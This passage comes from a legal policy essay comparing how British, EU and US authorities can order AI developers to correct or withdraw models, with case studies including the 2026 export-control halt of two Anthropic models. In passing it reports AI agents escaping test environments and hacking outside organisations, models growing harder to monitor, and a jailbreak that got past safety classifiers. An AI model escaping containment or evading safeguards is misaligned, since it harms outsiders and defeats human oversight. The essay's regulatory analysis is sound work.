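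But a court can issue an injunction as narrow as a good improvement notice, requiring one safeguard or forbidding one kind of test. A judge can also adjust it later and punish a company that disobeys. A company has to be able to tell what an injunction requires, just as BT Fleet had to with its notice. The request to restrict self-improving models until someone demonstrates their alignment would therefore be much harder to turn into a workable order, because there is no accepted way to demonstrate alignment.

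The threat of a suit can also produce changes without a judgment. Meta's settlement is the best example, although the states had to take the company to trial to get it. OpenAI may be more willing to negotiate because it has filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. According to The Innovation Attorney, the company will have to tell investors about material legal proceedings, and an order restricting its product could worry them more than a fine. OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, two months after Florida sued, but it also faced many private suits and much public criticism, so it is hard to know how much Florida's suit contributed.

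Attorneys general therefore have something like an enforcement pyramid, with letters at the bottom, then subpoenas, negotiations, suits and injunctions. The pyramid has a gap in the middle, because an attorney general can subpoena evidence from a company but, unlike a British inspector, cannot make an unwilling company change anything without first persuading a judge.

In return, a developer gets more protection from a mistaken order. A judge independent of the attorney general hears both sides before imposing anything beyond a short emergency order, and each side can challenge the other's experts. This matters particularly when the attorney general is elected and may gain votes by attacking an unpopular company. The protection is incomplete, though. Private plaintiffs usually have to put up money to compensate the defendant if a preliminary injunction turns out to be wrong, but California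 exempts public authorities.

A state can also sue without first creating a specialist agency. The eight attorneys general relied on consumer protection laws that predate ChatGPT, and a state can hire experts to supply the technical knowledge its own lawyers lack. Private groups can sue too. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which three other organisations joined, seeks an injunction from a California court against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over incidents involving AI agents. Private plaintiffs under that law must show that they lost money or property, which could be difficult for campaign groups.

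Without a specialist agency, however, a state may not find out about a problem until it harms an outsider. OpenAI says it learned of the July attack from Hugging Face, days after the attack began, so even a same-day injunction could not have stopped it.

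## Powers that regulators already hold over AI models and systems

The European Union already has a specialist agency for frontier models, the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. It can demand documents from a developer, test its models, and require it to correct or withdraw them, all without going to court first. National authorities and the Commission share enforcement of the EU's 2024 AI Act (Marcelin 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*), but only the Commission supervises general-purpose models. Its enforcement powers over them began on 2 August 2026.

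Every developer of such a model must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. If the model poses "systemic risk", the developer must also assess and mitigate that risk, secure the model and report serious incidents. Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* reproduces the definition of systemic risk, which covers risks that come from the most capable models, could spread widely and could significantly affect public health, safety, security or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws.

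The duty to mitigate systemic risk is close to a general duty, because the Act does not specify which safeguards are enough. A voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to comply, much as an Approved Code of Practice does in British safety law. According to the European Commission, most relevant developers have signed the voluntary code.

### Information requests and evaluations

Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission require a developer to hand over its documentation and any other information needed to judge whether it is complying with the Act. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for a false or incomplete answer. British inspectors can also demand documents. An information request is stronger than advice because the developer has to answer it, but it does not oblige the developer to change the model.

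Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, or to check whether the developer is complying if documents are not enough to determine this. It must first consult a board of national representatives. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) then set detailed rules. Testers can ask for the model's weights, the computers that host it, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would record what the testers do. When it appoints an expert, it has to consider any contracts that person has had with AI developers in at least the previous 12 months. The precaution is sensible, but it may rule out many of the people who know most about frontier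 models.

These powers serve the same purpose as an inspector's visit, but they have to be more intrusive because an inspector cannot detect a dangerous capability by walking around a data centre.

### Orders to correct or withdraw a model

The closest equivalents to British notices are in *Article 93*. Where "necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request a developer to:

- comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and appointing a representative in the EU;
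- mitigate a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it;
- restrict the model's availability on the EU market, withdraw it or recall it.

The word "request" is misleading, because the Commission can fine a developer that does not do what it asks.

An order to comply resembles an improvement notice but covers few duties. It does not cover the duties in Article 55 to assess and mitigate systemic risk. If a developer neglects those, the Commission can fine it, but apparently has to evaluate the model before it can order particular safeguards. A British inspector can serve an improvement notice based on what she saw that morning. However, the Commission can order a developer to mitigate a risk even if the developer has not broken the law, whereas an improvement notice always requires a breach.

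An order to restrict, withdraw or recall a model looks like a prohibition notice, but Article 93 sets no test of danger for it. Read literally, the Article requires an evaluation before the Commission can order a modest safeguard, but not before it can ban the model. This may be a drafting oversight, and it probably matters little in practice, because EU law requires official measures to be proportionate and a court would expect the Commission to have good evidence before it took a model off the market.

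The Commission must usually give a developer at least ten working days to respond before acting against it. This minimum comes from an older EU law on product safety, and Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* confirms that the Act gives developers the procedural rights in that law. If health, safety or another public interest makes the matter urgent, the Commission can act first, but it must hear the developer as soon as possible afterwards.

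The implementing regulation also contains an emergency power that resembles an immediate prohibition notice. Before opening formal proceedings, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning the evidence at first sight points to one, while a British inspector can issue a prohibition notice without such a finding.

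This emergency power may be vulnerable in court. The Commission adopted the regulation under two provisions that let it settle the details of evaluations and of proceedings for fines, and neither mentions emergency bans. A developer could argue that the Commission has given itself a power that the EU's legislators never granted. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model, and that the regulation only sets out how to do so urgently. It is also unclear whether the Commission could fine a developer for defying an interim order, because the list of conduct it can fine includes defying a measure under Article 93 but does not mention interim measures.

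### Negotiated commitments

The AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with a developer before it requests information, access or a measure. The European Commission calls technical dialogues about compliance its "first tool of choice". In this respect, the EU system closely follows the enforcement pyramid.

Such a dialogue starts like an inspector's advice but can end in a binding commitment. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers to take particular steps, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. If the developer breaks the commitment, the Commission can reopen any proceedings it had closed.

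Binding commitments from a developer could suit frontier AI better than an order the AI Office wrote alone. The developer usually knows more about which safeguards would work, and it cannot easily complain later that its own proposal was impossible or unclear. But it may offer whatever is cheapest, and an office short of experts may accept. British inspectors face a milder version of this problem when they discuss the wording of a notice with the business before issuing it.

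### Fines and challenges in court

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act, misleads the Commission, refuses access to a model or defies a measure under Article 93. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million, or about 11 days' revenue. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

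Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. It has five years from the end of the conduct to impose the fine, and the period restarts with each step it takes in the investigation. Nobody can be imprisoned under these provisions for defying the Commission, whereas defying a British notice is a crime.

The EU's Court of Justice can review every decision the Commission takes under the Act, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*. The developer normally has two months to bring a case, which goes first to the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts. The judges can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. They can also annul an order to change or withdraw a model but, unlike a British tribunal, they cannot replace it with a better one.

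A challenge does not suspend the Commission's decision. Under Article 278 of the EU's founding treaty, the developer has to ask for a suspension, and the court will grant one only if:

- the developer has a plausible case;
- it would suffer serious and irreparable harm before the judgment;
- the balance of interests favours it.

Financial loss does not usually count as irreparable unless it threatens the company's survival, which would be hard for the richest developers to show.

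An EU order to correct a model would stay in force during a court challenge, whereas an appeal automatically suspends a British improvement notice. The EU rule suits AI better, because a developer might otherwise replace the faulty model before the case ended. But it also means a mistaken order can do more harm, and EU judges tend to defer to the Commission on complex technical questions. They usually judge a decision by the information available when the Commission made it, an approach similar to one the UK Supreme Court rejected in *Chevron*.

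| EU power | Closest British equivalent | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Structured dialogue | Advice | The developer's promises can become binding |
| Information request | Inspector's demand for documents | Changes nothing about the model |
| Evaluation | Inspector's visit | Requires consultation with a board first |
| Order to comply | Improvement notice | Omits the main safety duties |
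| Order to mitigate a risk | Improvement notice | Requires an evaluation, but no breach |
| Order to restrict, withdraw or recall | Prohibition notice | Has no stated test of danger, and concerns supply to the market |
| Interim measure | Immediate prohibition notice | Requires an apparent breach |

### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one. The questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers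 from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU. Mätzler describes the supervision before August as very cooperative.

By then the Commission was also under pressure to respond to incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked outside organisations. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was time for the companies to get their house in order, and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. The EU's cybersecurity agency was already testing a leading model from each company.

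The tactic resembles one that Ayres and Braithwaite describe, but OpenAI and Anthropic had never seen the Commission use any of its stronger powers, so they had little reason to think a recall was likely.

Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed in October that such requests asked about security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

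In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. In an open letter described in the newsletter, three advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged the EU to follow the requests with the rest of its powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

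The Commission was still assessing the answers in early December (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It may open formal proceedings that month, though *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the decision could slip into January. Four months after its powers began, the Commission does not appear to have fined any developer or ordered one to correct, restrict or withdraw a model.

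Staffing may be one reason for the slow start. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people just before enforcement began, about one for each company that received a request in August, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* An order to mitigate a systemic risk requires an evaluation first, so a shortage of evaluators limits how many such orders the Commission can issue.

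The Commission's procedural rules for AI models came into force on 10 August, but it is still writing those for AI systems, the products that companies build on top of models. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, responded to the draft in November. Its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* broadly supports the draft's rules on time limits for penalties and on letting companies see the evidence against them. It asks for equal treatment over deadlines and for more protection for third parties who give the Commission information. That protection is important for AI because employees and outside researchers may notice a fault long before an official does.

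### Whether the Act covers unreleased models

Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover the incidents behind the Commission's possible cases against OpenAI and Anthropic, because the agents escaped while the companies were testing them. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, quoted in Springlex's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Article 2(8) also exempts research, testing and development before that point.

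Commission officials disagree, according to Faisal. They argue that the exemption no longer applies once an agent affects people outside the laboratory, such as EU users of the company it hacked. Their reading makes sense as policy, since an exemption for experiments should not cover damage to strangers. But it fits the wording less well, because both passages depend on whether the model is on the market, and neither mentions the research's effects.

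The Commission has a better argument if a company uses an unreleased model for real work. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) points out that an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role in OpenAI's incident, and argues that models a company never releases may still fall under the Act. One of the Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, supports this by suggesting that a developer's own model can be exempt only if the developer uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes most of the code for a company's public products might fail that test.

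Even if the Act applies, the Commission may not be able to stop internal use. Its strongest orders restrict a model's availability on the market, or withdraw or recall it, which would not clearly stop the developer from running it privately. An order to mitigate a systemic risk might go further, for instance by requiring better isolation during tests. No court has ruled on any of this, and the Commission would take a considerable legal risk if its first order concerned a model that nobody outside the company could use.

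### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The authority said that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models, and did not check users' ages. It acted under the EU's general privacy law, so it did not need any legislation about AI.

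OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy the next day. On 11 April the authority set conditions for lifting the ban, most of them due by the end of the month. OpenAI had to, among other things, explain its data processing, let people object to the use of their data for training, and ask users to confirm their age. It had until 30 September to introduce a more thorough age-verification system. OpenAI made enough changes to restore the service on 28 April, four weeks after blocking it.

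The authority had in effect served a prohibition notice and then an improvement notice. The ban was probably so short because OpenAI knew from the list of conditions exactly what would end it. The case also showed the limits of ordering a developer to correct a model. OpenAI let people ask it to erase false information about them, but said that correcting the errors was technically impossible at the time.

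The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied the ban's effects on programmers by comparing more than 8,000 users of the coding site GitHub in Italy and other European countries. They found that the Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered. Italians also made more use of tools for getting around internet blocks. Some users can therefore get around a national ban on a hosted model, and for them the disruption can be sharp but brief. A ban would probably be more disruptive today, when far more businesses depend on such models.

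In December 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million after a longer investigation. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal. The fine came 21 months after the order, which had led OpenAI to change the product within a month.

### California's suspension of Cruise

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

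California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial service on 24 October, effective immediately. The department said the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test its cars with a human driver on board, so the order removed the danger while letting the company keep improving its software. Two days later Cruise voluntarily paused its driverless service in the rest of the country, and in November it recalled 950 cars to update their software.

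The department could have acted sooner if it had known what happened. Its officials said that Cruise first showed them a video that ended before the car dragged the woman, and that they did not receive the full version until 13 October. A law firm hired by Cruise found that staff tried to play the whole video but were interrupted by a poor internet connection, and that staff did not mention the dragging. An official who can stop a product still depends on the company for information, which is a good reason to punish companies heavily for misleading answers, as the EU can.

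Cruise never resumed its driverless taxi service, and General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024. The suspension was one cause, but the business was also losing large amounts of money and the accident had badly damaged its reputation. Still, the case shows that an order an official issues in a day can have serious consequences for a company.

The department also had a licensing power that AI regulators mostly lack. Companies need its permit to run driverless cars on public roads in California, so it could stop Cruise by suspending permission it had already granted. Developers do not need a licence to release a frontier model in the EU or Britain, so an official who wants to stop a developer has to use a power that covers companies that need no permission to operate, such as a prohibition notice.

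### Whether a British inspector could act today

British inspectors have that power over almost every kind of business, but nobody appears to have used it to correct or halt a frontier model. Section 3 of the 1974 Act, which protects people who do not work for the employer, could in principle apply to a hosted model, which runs on the developer's servers and which people use over the internet. The developer is an employer, running the model is part of its business, and the model's users might be exposed to risk.

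Courts have read section 3 broadly. In 1993 the Court of Appeal held that London's Science Museum broke the law by exposing the public to a possible danger from bacteria in its cooling towers, and that prosecutors did not have to prove anybody had inhaled them. In 2007 a jury convicted the Metropolitan Police of breaching section 3 in the operation in which officers shot Jean Charles de Menezes, an innocent man they had mistaken for a terrorist. If section 3 covers a police operation, it could plausibly cover a chatbot that gives lethal medical advice.

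The Act defines personal injury to include any impairment of a person's physical or mental condition. An inspector who thought a chatbot was driving vulnerable users into psychosis could therefore argue that it posed a risk of serious personal injury.

The main legal obstacle is that the Act applies only in Great Britain and a few other places, such as offshore installations, while most frontier developers are American and run their models on servers abroad. No court appears to have decided whether section 3 covers harm to a user in Britain from a business conducted in California. An inspector could serve a notice on the developer's British subsidiary, but a subsidiary that only sells subscriptions may not control the model. The notice could then fail because it was served on the wrong recipient, like the notices to the existing temple in Irvine.

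Google DeepMind would be an easier target because it has its headquarters in London, where its staff develop frontier models. But Camden council could be responsible for enforcement instead of HSE, because local authorities normally handle enforcement in offices. The council and HSE could agree to transfer the case to HSE, but HSE would still have to find people who understood the model.

Misuse causes another difficulty. If a user deliberately turns a model into a weapon, the developer can argue that the user, not its business, created the risk. That argument is weaker if the misuse was foreseeable and a cheap safeguard would have prevented it. An inspector would still have to decide which safeguards were reasonably practicable.

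HSE describes a much narrower role for itself. In its published statement on regulating AI, it says its remit covers AI that affects health and safety in workplaces, and the design and supply of machinery and equipment used at work. It expects employers to assess the risks of the AI they use, including cyberattacks, and to control them so far as is reasonably practicable. The statement is aimed at employers and equipment suppliers, and does not present HSE as a supervisor of general-purpose models.

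The 1974 Act also places duties on people who design or supply articles for use at work. These duties clearly apply to a robot with a model built into it. They may not apply to a model that a business uses over the internet, because the Act defines an article for use at work as plant or a component of plant, and it is doubtful whether a remote service is either.

An inspector would have a much simpler case against a business that uses AI dangerously. If a warehouse business let a model steer its forklift trucks and the trucks kept nearly hitting people, an inspector could order the business to stop that day. The inspector would not have to decide where the model was running or who had trained it, but the order would not stop the developer from supplying the same model to other warehouses.

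## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two most capable models three days after releasing them. The order took the models offline worldwide, whereas Italy's earlier action against ChatGPT applied only in Italy. The US government issued its order under export control law, which Congress wrote mainly to keep American goods and technology from foreign adversaries, and did so without a judge's approval.

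### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners, for defending computer systems. Fable 5 was available to the public. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that smaller AI systems called classifiers monitored its conversations and blocked anything resembling a cyberattack. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so that a minor failure would not expose the dangerous abilities. According to Fortune (2026), an older model, Opus 4.8, answered the blocked requests instead.

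Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a jailbreak, or a way around the classifiers. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, alerted the administration. Understanding AI's *The MAGA power struggle that could decide the fate of Anthropic* cites a Politico report that senior officials then spent 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. In a call on Friday 12 June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the safeguards and argued that this jailbreak was too specific to be as risky as a broader one.

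At 5:21 that afternoon Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Without a licence, the company could no longer give any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model, in the United States or abroad. The law firm HSF Kramer writes that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

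Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic said then that it was still coordinating with the government about giving Mythos 5 to its other partners.

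### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

Press reports disagree about whether the letter gave a reason. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, states that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, which draws on Reuters, reports that he warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere would get the models. Both can be right, because Lutnick cited a legal test without facts showing that the models met it.

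Officials and their allies gave at least three explanations elsewhere:

- David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said the jailbreak could help someone operate a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model.
- An unnamed official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.
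- Semafor reported that officials thought a company with access to Mythos, reportedly a South Korean telecoms provider, was too close to China. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, cautions that a similar account had a single source, and that Anthropic says nobody raised the issue with it.

Each explanation calls for a different remedy. Anthropic could improve a classifier or drop a partner, but it could do little to speed up repairs to the government's own systems.

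Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, said the government had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic described the technique as essentially asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix any flaws. The flaws the model found in the demonstration were minor and already known. Thousands of hours of testing before the release, some of it with the US government, had not produced a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new frontier models.

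Anthropic later tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report, and Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found them too. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model tested could do the same, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

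Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in this result, but others can repeat the tests, and the government does not appear to have published any evidence against them. How much the tests prove depends on why the government acted. Hoefer distinguishes between controlling a model because it adds to what an adversary can already do and controlling it simply because it has a sensitive ability. The tests are a good answer to the first concern but a weaker answer to the second, because the abilities restricted by Fable 5's classifiers were far greater than those in Amazon's report, and officials could reasonably worry that the next bypass would unlock those abilities.

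### How an "is informed" letter works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which exports need a licence, usually by publishing rules that apply to everybody. It can also send a single company a private letter, called an "is informed" letter, saying that the company now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement applies immediately and without public consultation. The bureau had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

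Anthropic could apply for licences, but it could hardly have obtained one for every foreign user of a public chatbot, so the requirement worked as a ban. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance.

Lutnick relied on two provisions. One lets the department require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of military intelligence use. The other, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds his use of the first provision odd, because it concerns users from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, while the letter covered foreigners of every nationality.

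### Whether using a hosted model is an export

A bigger problem for the government is that Anthropic may not have been exporting anything. A person in Paris who uses Fable 5 sends a question to Anthropic's servers and gets an answer. The model's weights, its trained parameters, never leave the servers.

Export law also treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, called a deemed export. But a user of Fable 5 does not see its weights or source code. The bureau explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not in itself a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

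The government could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this. The *Harvard Law Review* essay argues that the mere possibility of copying a model should not count as a release, just as the rules on deemed exports exclude finished programs even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from them to the source code.

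In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government. He argues that some of a model's answers could fall within the export rules' definition of technology, which includes information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as equipment for cyberattacks. Giving such an answer to a foreigner would then be an export, and the department could defend a blanket ban as a precaution if it could not trust Anthropic's classifiers. He therefore calls the legal framework "facially plausible", but he thinks it far from clear that remote use is itself an export. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

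Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The letter imposes the licence requirement on the two models themselves and does not mention dangerous answers or the controlled items those answers might help someone build, so his theory is harder to use in its defence. The government's case is strongest when applied to people who can copy the weights, such as some of Anthropic's foreign employees, and weakest when applied to ordinary users. Yet the public model had to go offline because of the ban on ordinary foreign users.

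### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Anthropic did not sue, but its customer Legion LegalTech did, on 23 June, in a federal court in Washington. Legion, an American company with staff in Canada, had built its legal software on Fable 5. The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction. Legion argued that the department had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also argued that the models counted as "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some economic sanctions.

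Legion dropped the case once access returned, as its lawyers confirm in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. So no court has decided whether the order was lawful, and the department could send a similar letter at any time.

HSF Kramer suggests that other companies might also get faster results by negotiating than by suing. That is probably good advice for a company losing revenue every day, but negotiating leaves the law unsettled. An 18-day halt will usually end before a court can rule on it. The British system deals with this better, since Clancy Docwra could still get its notice cancelled long after restarting work.

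### The letter compared with a British prohibition notice

Both kinds of order take effect without a court's approval, and disobeying either is a crime. They differ on almost everything else.

| | Commerce Department's letter | British prohibition notice |
|---|---|---|
| Stated test | Unacceptable risk of use by, or diversion to, foreign military intelligence | Risk of serious personal injury |
| Reasons | Cited the legal test, but not the facts behind it | Inspector must state what creates the risk |
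| Scope | Access by any foreign national, which in practice meant all access | The dangerous activity |
| Conditions for lifting | None stated; lasted until the department changed its mind | Business may restart once it has fixed the stated problems |
| Publication | Private, until the press obtained it | Public register, after any appeal |
| Appeal | To a senior official in the same department, with limited review by courts | To an independent tribunal, which can cancel or change the notice |

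The lack of conditions for lifting the ban probably mattered most to Anthropic. A British inspector worried about the jailbreak would have had to describe it in the notice. Anthropic could then have trained a better classifier and put Fable 5 back online without asking permission, at the risk of prosecution if the classifier did not work. Under the letter, Anthropic had to satisfy Lutnick, who had not said what he required. On 26 June he partly relaxed the ban but reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports.

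The appeal rules are also much weaker. The 2018 Act exempts export control decisions from the statute that Americans normally use to challenge federal agencies in court. A company can still argue that the department exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution, but it would struggle to get a judge to consider whether the model was dangerous, which is the main question in a British appeal.

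However, the British test would have made it harder to stop Fable 5. A cyberattack could kill people by disabling a hospital or a power grid, but many attacks only steal money or data, and section 22 does not cover those. An inspector would also have had to connect a few minor software flaws to a risk of serious injury. People who think the government was right to act could fairly call this a defect in the British law.

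In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a statute, through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Days earlier, Amodei had published an essay calling for a similar power, with protection against political favouritism.

### What the shutdown achieved

The case shows that a developer can withdraw a hosted model within hours. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and took it offline the same evening. It could act that quickly because it ran the model itself and chose to obey, so the case can't be used to judge how quickly an open-weight model could be withdrawn.

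The order also weakens the objection that no official would dare to withdraw a popular model. But the government acted on the third day, before many businesses could have come to depend on Fable 5. It would be much harder to withdraw a model that had been running software in hospitals or banks for a year.

It is doubtful whether the halt made anybody safer. Nobody has publicly linked an attack to the jailbreak, and an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could have used Kimi K2.7 for the same task. Meanwhile, companies that were using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own systems lost access to it for two weeks. The halt might still have prevented a more serious jailbreak, but there is no evidence anyone was close to one.

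The clearest benefit was a new classifier, which Anthropic trained with the government's help. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupts harmless programming work more often. The Commerce Department's own AI testing centre examined both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, it is hard to see why the old safeguards justified a worldwide shutdown.

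An improvement notice might have produced the same classifier without taking the model offline. Officials began with persuasion, as Ayres and Braithwaite recommend. When that failed, they had no power to order that the fault be fixed by a deadline, so they went almost directly from a phone call to a ban.

### The terms of return and the licensing debate

Anthropic promised to give the government earlier pre-release access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to report significant jailbreaks quickly. It also offered staff and computing power for joint research. Lutnick's letter of 26 June mentions a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but does not explain it. It is not clear whether the government could enforce any of these promises, except by threatening another letter.

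OpenAI also changed its plans, saying the government had asked it to. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news". The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, as the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* recounts.

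The think tank argues that developers now effectively need permission to release a frontier model. President Trump's executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary system for developers to show the government a model up to 30 days before release, and had expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department shut down Fable 5. Lutnick's wording supports this argument. In a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, he said the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model.

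The government's power is closer to a veto than to licensing. Under a licensing system, releasing a model without permission is illegal, whereas an American developer can still do so and risk receiving a letter. OpenAI's cautious launch suggests that developers will ask first rather than take that risk. This fits Ayres and Braithwaite's theory, in which the threat of a severe sanction makes persuasion work. But the theory also requires firms to know what they must do to avoid the sanction. Saif Khan, an adviser in the Biden administration, complained to Politico of an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", as quoted by PYMNTS.

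The testing framework required by the executive order could have addressed that complaint. The White House said it had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, but would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using them, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents. In September the government released 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to the AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The government later refused to hand over key documents despite an agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In mid-October the public still did not know which models the framework covered, as Conner (2026)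 points out in *The Many Open Questions*.

The government could reasonably keep its tests for hacking ability secret, since a detailed list could help attackers, and still publish the threshold for restricting a model, the procedure and the right of appeal. HSE publishes its guidance to inspectors on when and how to serve a notice.

### Was the order political?

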